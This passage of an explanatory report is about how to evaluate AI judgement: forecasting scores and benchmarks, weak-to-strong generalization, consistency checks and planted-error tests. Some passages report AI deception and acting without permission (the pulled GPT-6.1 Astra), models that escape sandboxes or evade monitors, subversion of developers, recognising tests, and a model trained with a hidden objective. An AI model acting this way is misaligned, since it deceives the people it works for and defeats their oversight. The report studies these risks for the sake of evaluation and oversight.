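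OpenAI's guidelines include a version of the usual remedy for bias. Someone from another team writes a dissent report looking for holes in the case for a training run, and the training team has to respond, according to 卜淑情's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case.

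The dissenter and the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, so they share an interest in the company's success. There is some evidence that unfavourable findings can still stop a product. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it to be more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. Thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they work by listing risks, which protects only against dangers that someone has thought of.

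OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. But Butler and Finelli's objection that separately written programs may fail together applies more strongly here, because a model able to break out of its sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor, and may try both on the same occasion. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the sandbox to look for weaknesses. This tests the sandbox against a capable opponent but does not measure how often several layers would fail at once.

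Outside review began on a small scale that month. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not reward them for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
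- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about tests is weak if the models can recognise them. The record of internal use partly avoids this problem, but it includes only the attempts that somebody noticed. Both therefore depend heavily on the claim that monitors could detect the reasoning, so that claim deserves scrutiny first. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. Thezvi considers the assessors credible but notes that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,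 Sam Altman, promised in September.

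## Scoring judgements whose outcomes arrive later

An engineer can run a controller for thousands of hours before anyone relies on it, but a forecast of next year's demand for a treatment can be checked only once, after the decision it informs. People can still keep a record of many forecasts from the same source and score them as the outcomes arrive.

### Good judgements and good outcomes

Suppose an adviser gives treatment A a 70% chance of helping a patient, and the patient does not improve. The forecast may still have been right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Choosing A may also have been right if the alternative had a 40% chance. A reckless decision can likewise turn out well.

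A long run of forecasts can provide evidence that the adviser's probabilities are wrong. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance, between 61 and 79 of them will happen about 95% of the time. If only 50 happen, the adviser's 70% was almost certainly too high. Ten events provide much weaker evidence, since five or fewer would happen about 15% of the time even if 70% was the right probability for each.

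### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to mark a probability against an outcome. If p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score is

(p − x)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's score is the average over all her questions.

Suppose she believes the probability is q but reports p. By her own lights, her expected score is

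q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use this identity in *Foresight Arena* to show that a forecaster expects the lowest, and therefore best, score when she reports what she believes. The last term does not depend on her report, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

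Many natural scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between p and x, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

Even under a proper scoring rule, a prize for the top score can give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football forecasting contest in his university department. With a few matches left, he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he believed. Players just behind a leader have the opposite incentive and may exaggerate their probabilities in the hope of a lucky win. A developer who wants the top place on a leaderboard has the same incentives. MacKay's remedy is to collect every forecast in advance, which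 also prevents forecasters from updating as news arrives.

### Equal calibration, unequal skill

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not worth much. Suppose two forecasters predict which of 100 patients will finish a course of treatment, and 50 do.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Patients who finished | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
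| Ann | 50% for all 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for 50 patients, 20% for the other 50 | 40 of 50, and 10 of 50 | 0.16 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help a clinic decide whom to telephone. A standard formula separates the two qualities:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and here it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Resolution measures how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. Ann's is zero and Ben's is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

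If Ben had said 95% and 5% for the same two groups, he would have been overconfident and scored 0.1825. His user could correct for that by reading each 95% as 80% and each 5% as 20%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that this kind of correction improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. It could not help Ann, because she gave every patient the same number.

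The formula also makes scores on different questions hard to compare. If only 10 of the 100 patients had finished, a forecaster who said 10% for everyone would have scored 0.09, better than Ben's 0.16, without any ability to tell patients apart. One remedy is to compare each score with the score from always forecasting the base rate, and another is to compare forecasters on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does both, using 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

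### How long a record has to be

Two forecasters can be compared even though the true probability q of a one-off event is never known. If both answer the same question, the term q(1 − q) appears in both expected scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that the average difference in their scores therefore shows whose probabilities were closer to the true ones, apart from luck.

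Luck takes a long time to average out. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The random error in the average over n independent questions is 0.2/√n. For a difference of 0.02 to stand out at the usual 95% level, 1.96 of these errors must fit inside it:

n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384

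Even with 384 questions, the test would miss a true gap of 0.02 about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 0.02 as above it. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 785 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume a smaller standard deviation, 0.15, and test for an advantage in only one direction. They get 348 questions for a gap of 0.02 and 1,392 for a gap of 0.01, since halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

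*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated a contest in which the actual winner's forecasts were the true probabilities. That forecaster would have needed about 576 matches, or nine tournaments' worth, to have a 95% chance of finishing first, and most contests are far shorter.

Records are even less informative about rare events. By the same calculation, it would take about 15,000 questions to tell an honest forecast of 1 in 1,000 from a forecast of zero. Short tests without failures likewise reveal little about rare failures. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty, but only once the event occurs.

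### Keeping the answers out of the test

A forecasting record proves little if the forecaster could have known the answers. The safest test uses questions about events that have not happened yet. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, uses such questions in its AI benchmark, FutureEval. It also hides its professional forecasters' predictions from the competing AI bots, which could otherwise copy them. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, likewise uses only questions whose outcomes are still unknown, as Epoch AI notes. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast 104 football matches before kick-off.

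Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often run backtests, in which they ask a model about events that are already settled and try to limit it to what people knew beforehand. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found several ways that answers can leak. A search engine restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics for the query "jan 6", although that date became politically famous only in 2021. Models sometimes have information about events after their stated training cutoff. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a tester in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and includes only questions that are already settled, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. In one dataset, at least 10% of the questions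 were trivial for similar reasons.

Even a small leak of the outcome can make a forecaster look much better than it is. Suppose it would forecast 60% without any leak, and the event happens, for a score of 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 80%, the score falls to 0.04, which is three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that the standard check for leaks, which compares a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff, does not work. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model's training data legitimately contains more information about events close to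 its cutoff. A better check uses a comparable model whose training ended before any of the events, though a suitable one may not exist.

For these reasons, early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters deserve little weight. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest on 177 questions in which an AI system scored 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. The AI was ahead only after a calibration correction that the crowd did not get, and it did not keep its lead on other questions. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the random error on 177 questions would be about 0.015, or about eight times the reported gap.

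### AI forecasters against people in 2025 and 2026

The table gives results from tests on open questions. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Metaculus team score is logarithmic, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Comparison | When | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, best bots as a team against ten professionals | Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.0 (95% interval −28.6 to −11.4) |
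| The same comparison | January to May 2026 | 99 | −1.3 (−4.9 to 2.4) |
| ForecastBench, best AI against superforecasters | January 2026 | None in common | Brier 0.102 against 0.085 |
| The same comparison | July 2026 | Human forecasts from 2024 | No significant difference |
| Metaculus Cup, open to all | Summer 2026 | About 50 | AI first, second and fifth |
| *LLM-SoccerArena*, best model against bookmakers | 2026 | 104 | Brier 0.497 against 0.498 |

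The football scores look worse because each match has three possible results, and the score adds up the squared errors for all three. A forecast that gives each result a probability of one third would score 0.667.

The Metaculus team comparison is the cleanest, since both sides answered the same questions and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. It shows that the bots improved greatly in a year. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the 2026 questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The interval for the difference between the teams' scores includes zero, so the test does not show which team was better. As individuals, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

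ForecastBench's claim is harder to assess. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, explains that the newest models and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common, so the organisers adjusted the scores for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July there was no statistically significant difference between the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). This result is consistent with equal accuracy but does not establish it. The institute warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

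Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also raises the problem of copying. On questions taken from prediction markets, an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none had beaten the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters hadn't either. Matching them on these questions may therefore require little more than repeating the market price, which doesn't help someone whose question has no market.

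On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A season has only about fifty questions (Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) and hundreds of entrants, so winning always takes some luck. But two other bots finished in the top five, and one of them had come third in the spring. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so many high places, though the human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

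Trading profits are weaker evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than scores are. One developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Profit depends on the size and timing of bets as well as on accuracy, and people mostly hear about the traders who won.

These results put the best AI forecasters close to the best people on questions that settle within a few months, but do not show which is ahead. They would also be a poor basis for choosing among the leading models, since none of the 21 comparisons between models in *LLM-SoccerArena* was statistically significant.

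### Outcomes seen only for some cases

Sometimes the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Bail is the standard example. A court learns whether the defendants it releases return for trial, but not what the detained ones would have done. Suppose it releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and 60 of them fail to return, a failure rate of 10%. If the court had released everyone, the rate could have been anything from 6% to 46%, depending on how many of the other 400 would have returned.

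An AI tested only on released defendants can look better than it is. Courts detain some people for reasons missing from the file, such as a threat made at the hearing. If two defendants have identical files and the court releases only one, that one is probably safer, so the AI's record will understate the danger of releasing the other.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges in New York to get round part of the problem. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let an algorithm choose which of them to detain, until the overall detention rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then use actual outcomes to compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judge's. Their simulations suggested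 that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The method needs many decision-makers with similar cases, and it cannot test decisions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

A more direct correction is to approve some rejected cases at random. A lender could approve a random 2% of the applicants its AI would refuse and count each of them fifty times when calculating the AI's error rate. The lender would lose money when these loans defaulted, and the estimate would be noisy because it would rest on few people. In a bail court, randomly releasing defendants the AI would detain could lead to crimes against members of the public.

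### Advice that changes the outcome

A useful warning can get a bad score because people act on it and prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance that a hospital will run out of beds next week unless it acts, and the manager opens another ward, which reduces the chance to 10%. Over many such weeks, the AI's average Brier score would be 0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.58, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Customers may withdraw their money from a bank because an AI forecast that it would fail, and if the bank then fails, the AI gets a good score.

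Keeping the forecasts sealed until the outcomes arrive stops them from influencing those outcomes, but nobody can use them in the meantime. Conditional forecasts are more practical. The AI gives one probability of a shortage if the ward opens and another if it stays closed, and the hospital scores only the one whose condition came about. Managers open wards when they expect trouble, so the weeks used to score each forecast are not typical. Deciding at random in some borderline weeks would solve this, but it would lead to some shortages that the hospital could have prevented.

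AI systems with a good record on ordinary questions may not do as well on conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts matter to anyone choosing between policies, who usually needs to know what would happen under each.

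### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 384 assumes independent questions. Twenty questions about taxes, tariffs and appointments in one country may all depend on who wins its next election. If questions come in groups of m, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, 400 questions are worth about 60, and it would take nearly 2,600 to do the work of 384.

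Scoring can also reward gambling when many questions share a cause. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who thinks an election is evenly balanced can pick a winner and make every related forecast fit. If 20 questions depend entirely on the result, a forecaster who honestly answers 50% scores 0.25 on each. The gambler scores 0 on all of them if the pick is right and 1 if it is wrong. This is worse on average, but it gives the gambler an even chance of beating every honest competitor on a leaderboard that covers only that election.

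Analysts can correct the margin of error by treating each group of related questions as a single unit, but they have to decide which questions belong together, and the record then contains far fewer units. Drawing questions from many countries and subjects helps more, but it takes longer to arrange and makes less of the record relevant to a user who cares about one subject.

### From months to years

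Short-term questions make up most of the forecasting records because their answers arrive first. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the settled questions in ForecastBench tend to have the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. By contrast, a health service planning a hospital needs forecasts that look decades ahead.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts over moderate periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That supports using a record of a few months to choose between people for questions about the coming year, but it is not much evidence of how well they would forecast events in 2050.

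In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, asking 169 superforecasters and subject experts about both near and distant events. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had settled by mid-2025. Their short-range records therefore gave no reason to prefer either figure for 2100.

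Users can ask for a separate score for each horizon. If an AI beats the base rate by 0.10 at one month, 0.06 at six months and 0.01 at a year, its average score is misleading and its five-year forecasts probably add little. Splitting the record this way leaves fewer questions at each horizon, and the longest horizons have the fewest.

Evaluators can partly check a long-term forecast early by scoring predictions about milestones. For example, if they doubt an AI's ten-year forecast of a drug's benefits, they can score its prediction for blood pressure after one year. This assumes that the milestone predicts the final result, but some drugs have improved a measurement without helping patients. Consistency tests can also expose some bad forecasts before any outcome is known, though they miss forecasts that are wrong but consistent.

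The only direct test of a forecast is to wait for the outcome. By the time a model has a five-year record, its developer will probably have replaced it. Running an old model on questions that have since been settled avoids the wait, but it brings back the risk that search results will leak the answers, and it measures a system that nobody would now choose to use.

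## Testing judgement where no outcome will settle the question

A scored track record of forecasts gives the health service little help in judging its adviser's recommendation between treatments A and B, because no outcome will show whether that recommendation was right. The service needs other evidence about its adviser.

### Why nobody can prove that a judge is good

The best evidence would be a proof. Con-leche, the verified proof checker, has one because its developers could state "never accepts a proof of False" exactly in Lean. A similar proof about the adviser would need a definition of a good funding decision. Two officials who give different weight to young patients would write different definitions, and no proof could show which is right. Engineers could prove something narrower, such as that reordering the list of treatments never changes the recommendation, but this is also true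 of a program that always recommends the cheaper treatment.

Even where right answers have an exact definition, there is a limit on what anyone can have in a judge. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that may either answer a question or decline to, and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct.
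- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons.
- A system reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system that is accurate and trusted can also reason at human level. One version of the proof concerns deciding whether a computer program always stops. For an AI system A, they build a program G that takes as input another program P and a record T of A at work, and does the following.

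1. G checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always stops.
2. If it is not, G stops at once.
3. If it is, G runs P on the input (P, T) and then gives a different output from the one P gave.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because G runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P stops. But A can never conclude that G stops. If it did, there would be a record T of that conclusion. Given the input (G, T), G would then run itself on that same input and output something different from the result, which is impossible. People who trust A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always stops, while A has to leave the question unanswered.

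The limit remains even if some error is allowed. Suppose A must always stop and may state a probability only if it is within 0.25 of the truth. Panigrahy and Sharan show that there is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 and for which A always declines to answer.

The theorem has little bearing on whether to use a particular adviser. It shows that each accurate and trusted system fails on at least one problem, constructed from that system's own workings, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that the system might solve a vast number of others. Developers could retrain A to handle G, but the new system would have its own G. The theorem also doesn't give people a lasting advantage over machines, because a different AI that assumed A was accurate could write the same short proof. The proof depends on that assumption, and if A has ever wrongly certified a program, G may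 run for ever.

The definition of accuracy is also far stricter than anything a health service would ask for. An adviser that is right 95% of the time is not accurate in this sense, so the main theorem does not apply to it. The theorem rules out only a judge that is never wrong, that people know is never wrong, and that can do everything people can.

### What a novice can learn about an expert

Without a proof, the service is much like a patient whose two doctors disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. All five are somewhat weaker evidence when the expert is an AI.

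A novice can sometimes follow an expert's reasoning and see that it supports the conclusion. More often she can only watch the experts argue and notice, for example, that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, although he warns that quick and polished replies may come from skill at debating. With a language model, the warning matters more than the evidence, because it can produce a fluent reply to any objection, sound or not. Reasoning that the novice can follow is worth as much from a model as from a human expert.

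Agreement counts only to the extent that the experts could have disagreed. Suppose expert X endorses 80% of true claims of some kind and 20% of false ones. X's endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, which moves a novice from 50% confidence to 80%. Now expert Y endorses the claim as well. If X and Y judge independently and are equally good, the two factors multiply to 16 and the novice's confidence rises to 94%. But if Y repeats whatever X says 90% of the time, whether it is true or false, Y's endorsement adds nothing and confidence stays at 80%. Goldman's condition for Y to add anything is

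P(Y endorses, given that X endorses and the claim is true) > P(Y endorses, given that X endorses and the claim is false)

He compares experts who fail this condition to a guru's followers. Ten copies of one model fail it almost completely. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, as AI proof graders can.

A credential is a report by established experts that someone has mastered the methods and facts of a field. It supports conclusions about work that no exam covered because people who have the abilities an exam tests usually have others it doesn't test. Nobody has established that the same abilities go together in an AI, so passing a medical exam or getting high marks in mathematics is weak evidence about the quality of an AI's advice on budgets.

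A novice can discover an expert's interests more easily than most other things about the expert, and those interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that sells an AI has fees to protect, even though the AI itself has none. Training that rewards answers people like can also produce something like a bias towards pleasing the user, which no declaration of interests would reveal.

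Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people today cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can check. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something that other people do not. No later event will settle the choice between A and B, so any track record has to consist of answers to other questions. Goldman adds that a novice can reasonably extend trust from proven experts to the people they have trained. Extending trust from one version of a model to the next is riskier, because retraining can improve some abilities and damage others.

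*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices in this position can reliably get from doubt or unjustified belief to a better justified judgement. That worry is reasonable for a juror, who has only what the two witnesses provide. A user of AI is better placed in one respect, because an AI can answer ten thousand test questions, keep no memory of them, and then answer the same question in twenty different wordings. No human expert would do this, so users of AI can create evidence that nobody could collect about a person.

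### Questions whose answers the supervisors do not know

One way to create evidence is to stage the problem on questions that do have answers. The procedure has three steps.

1. The testers choose questions that specialists can answer but the people supervising the AI cannot.
2. The supervisors, using the AI and any method of oversight under test, decide which of its answers to accept.
3. The testers compare these decisions with the specialists' answers, which they have kept hidden.

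The result measures how well supervision works when the supervisors know less than they need to. In an early experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had people answer difficult questions with the help of a chatbot they knew was unreliable. These people did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than people without it.

The test needs questions that specialists answer much better than other people do. David Rein and colleagues built such a set, GPQA, in 2023 from graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the right field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would give 25%. The best models have since scored higher than the specialists, so testers who want to study the difficulties a supervisor faces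 need harder questions.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) proposes testing judgement with research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so the model cannot have read the results. The supervisors can come from outside the field. Working on such a project is closer to real judgement than taking an exam, because it involves many choices about what to try and how to interpret ambiguous findings.

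The weakness of all these tests is that they work only on questions specialists can answer. A health service could test whether its managers, with the AI's help, spot a badly analysed drug trial as reliably as a statistician would, but not whether they correctly weigh a young patient's life against an old patient's, because no specialist knows the correct weighting.

### From easy cases to hard ones

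Testers can also check whether skill learned on questions people can mark carries over to questions they cannot. They train a model on easy questions only, then test it on hard ones whose answers they have held back. In a 2024 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, training on easy questions usually brought 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard questions did. This is encouraging, but the hard questions were still exam-style questions with answers, so a model could do well without learning a new kind of judgement.

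A related test keeps the questions the same but uses a weak teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model stands in for human supervisors, and a large model stands in for an AI that knows more than they do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the test as a comparison of three models.

1. The researchers train a small model on correct answers. Suppose it then scores 60%.
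2. They have the small model label new questions, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. Suppose the large model scores 72%.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see what it can do with a perfect teacher. Suppose it scores 80%.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the small model and the well-taught large one that the badly taught large model covers:

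PGR = (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20 = 0.6

The PGR would be 0 if the large model copied its teacher's mistakes exactly and scored 60%, and 1 if it copied none of them and scored 80%. The measure becomes unstable when the gap is small. If the well-taught model had scored only 62%, an error of one percentage point in the middle figure would change the PGR by 0.5.

The 2023 results varied widely by task. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on standard language tasks when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, using a method that encouraged it to keep to its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the large models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The preference result is more worrying for judgement, because that task has the least to do with facts.

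Later work found that the teacher limits how well the method works. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in image recognition the PGR fell steadily as the teacher dropped further behind what the student could achieve. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that a student trained too long on a weak teacher's labels starts to fit the errors. Both findings are a problem for people who want to use the method to supervise systems far more capable than themselves, which is its most wanted use.

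In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model from a weak one's labels. According to Anthropic, two of its researchers had spent seven days improving the best published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents (nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder) reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Both models in the test were small, and the strong one was about eight times the size of the weak one. According to The Decoder's headline, the gains vanished in production, so a method that reaches a PGR near 1 on one pair of models may not work on another.

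Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, both to train the comparison model and to score all three. Nobody has correct answers for the choice between treatments, so the service would see only how often the strong model agrees with its supervisors. By that measure, a model that has learned the supervisors' mistakes looks better than one that avoids them.

### Whether the answers fit together

An evaluator can find some of an AI adviser's errors without knowing the correct answers, by checking whether the adviser contradicts itself. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that treatment A will reduce hospital admissions and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance that it will not. These should add up to 100% but come to 115%, so the errors in the two figures must total at least 15 percentage points, though the check does not show how much of the error is in each.

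A tester can write many such pairs. The chance that A reduces admissions and also saves money cannot exceed the chance that it reduces admissions. An adviser that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. The recommendation should stay the same if the patients' names or the wording of the facts change.

People often fail the last of these. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same result, 22% chose it. No outcome could show which choice was better, but the judgement was still faulty because the wording alone changed what people chose.

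Consistency also correlates with accuracy to some extent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and other researchers asked language models for forecasts that should be logically consistent with each other. The models that contradicted themselves less tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This is a reason to use such checks where the outcome will never be known, although the correlation might be weaker for questions about values than for forecasts.

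A judge can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. An adviser that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will always give an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%. An adviser that gives no weight to old people's interests may also do so consistently. Training a model to pass these checks can make the problem worse, because the model can become consistent by changing its good answers to match its bad ones. Africa and Mani (2026) found that training for consistency can strengthen bad tendencies a model already has. A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. If reordering the options changes the recommendation, the stated reasons did not decide it.

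### Planted errors

Another test measures how well a judge finds faults. Testers plant a known error in some sound pieces of work and count how many of these errors the judge reports. They leave other pieces unchanged and count the false alarms on those, because a judge that objects to everything would find every planted error.

Suppose an AI reviewer of drug trials finds 32 of 40 planted errors. Its detection rate is 80%, but because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%. The rate can also be used to estimate how many errors the reviewer misses in real work. If it finds 16 genuine errors in the evidence on treatments A and B, and it finds 80% of such errors, there were probably about 20 in total, so about 4 remain. Across the 95% interval, the number remaining ranges from about 2 to about 9.

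Human reviewers have done poorly on tests like this. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent a paper containing eight deliberate weaknesses to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who replied mentioned, on average, two of the weaknesses. A fair comparison between an AI and expert reviewers would use results like these rather than assume that the experts catch every error.

Researchers have also planted faults in AI systems to test the people who inspect them. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could converse with the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, but the result suggests that inspectors should ask for more than the ability to converse with a model.

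The estimate of 4 remaining errors assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. People can only plant errors they think of, so the test tends to leave out the mistakes that nobody thinks of. If the reviewer finds only 30% of real errors, its 16 findings imply about 53 in total, with 37 not yet found. Testers could instead use real errors that were discovered later, such as those in retracted papers, provided the AI has not read the retractions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, also with AI help, looks for them. The contest would show which kinds of error go undetected, as well as how many.

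### Why alignment research is a hard case

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers would like AI to do much of this research, because there are few human researchers and the systems they study are improving quickly. The central judgement in the field is whether the next model is safe enough to release. If a developer gets that wrong, it may learn of the mistake too late to correct it.

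In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that automating this research could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong. They set aside the possibility that the AI deliberately sabotages the work.

1. The research has to end in an overall assessment, which is a probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden objective. The probability has to be well calibrated, and the risk has to be low.
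2. Reaching that probability involves tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Research on these tasks will therefore contain errors that nobody notices.
3. The errors will probably be harder to find when AI does the research than when people do.
4. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Here the mistake may lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds it.
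5. AI researchers therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time, and no existing way of training them ensures that.

The second premise rests on two tasks. Researchers cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these show. They also have to combine many findings that may all be wrong for the same reason. The paper's example is ten studies that point to safety but all assume the same theory of how models behave.

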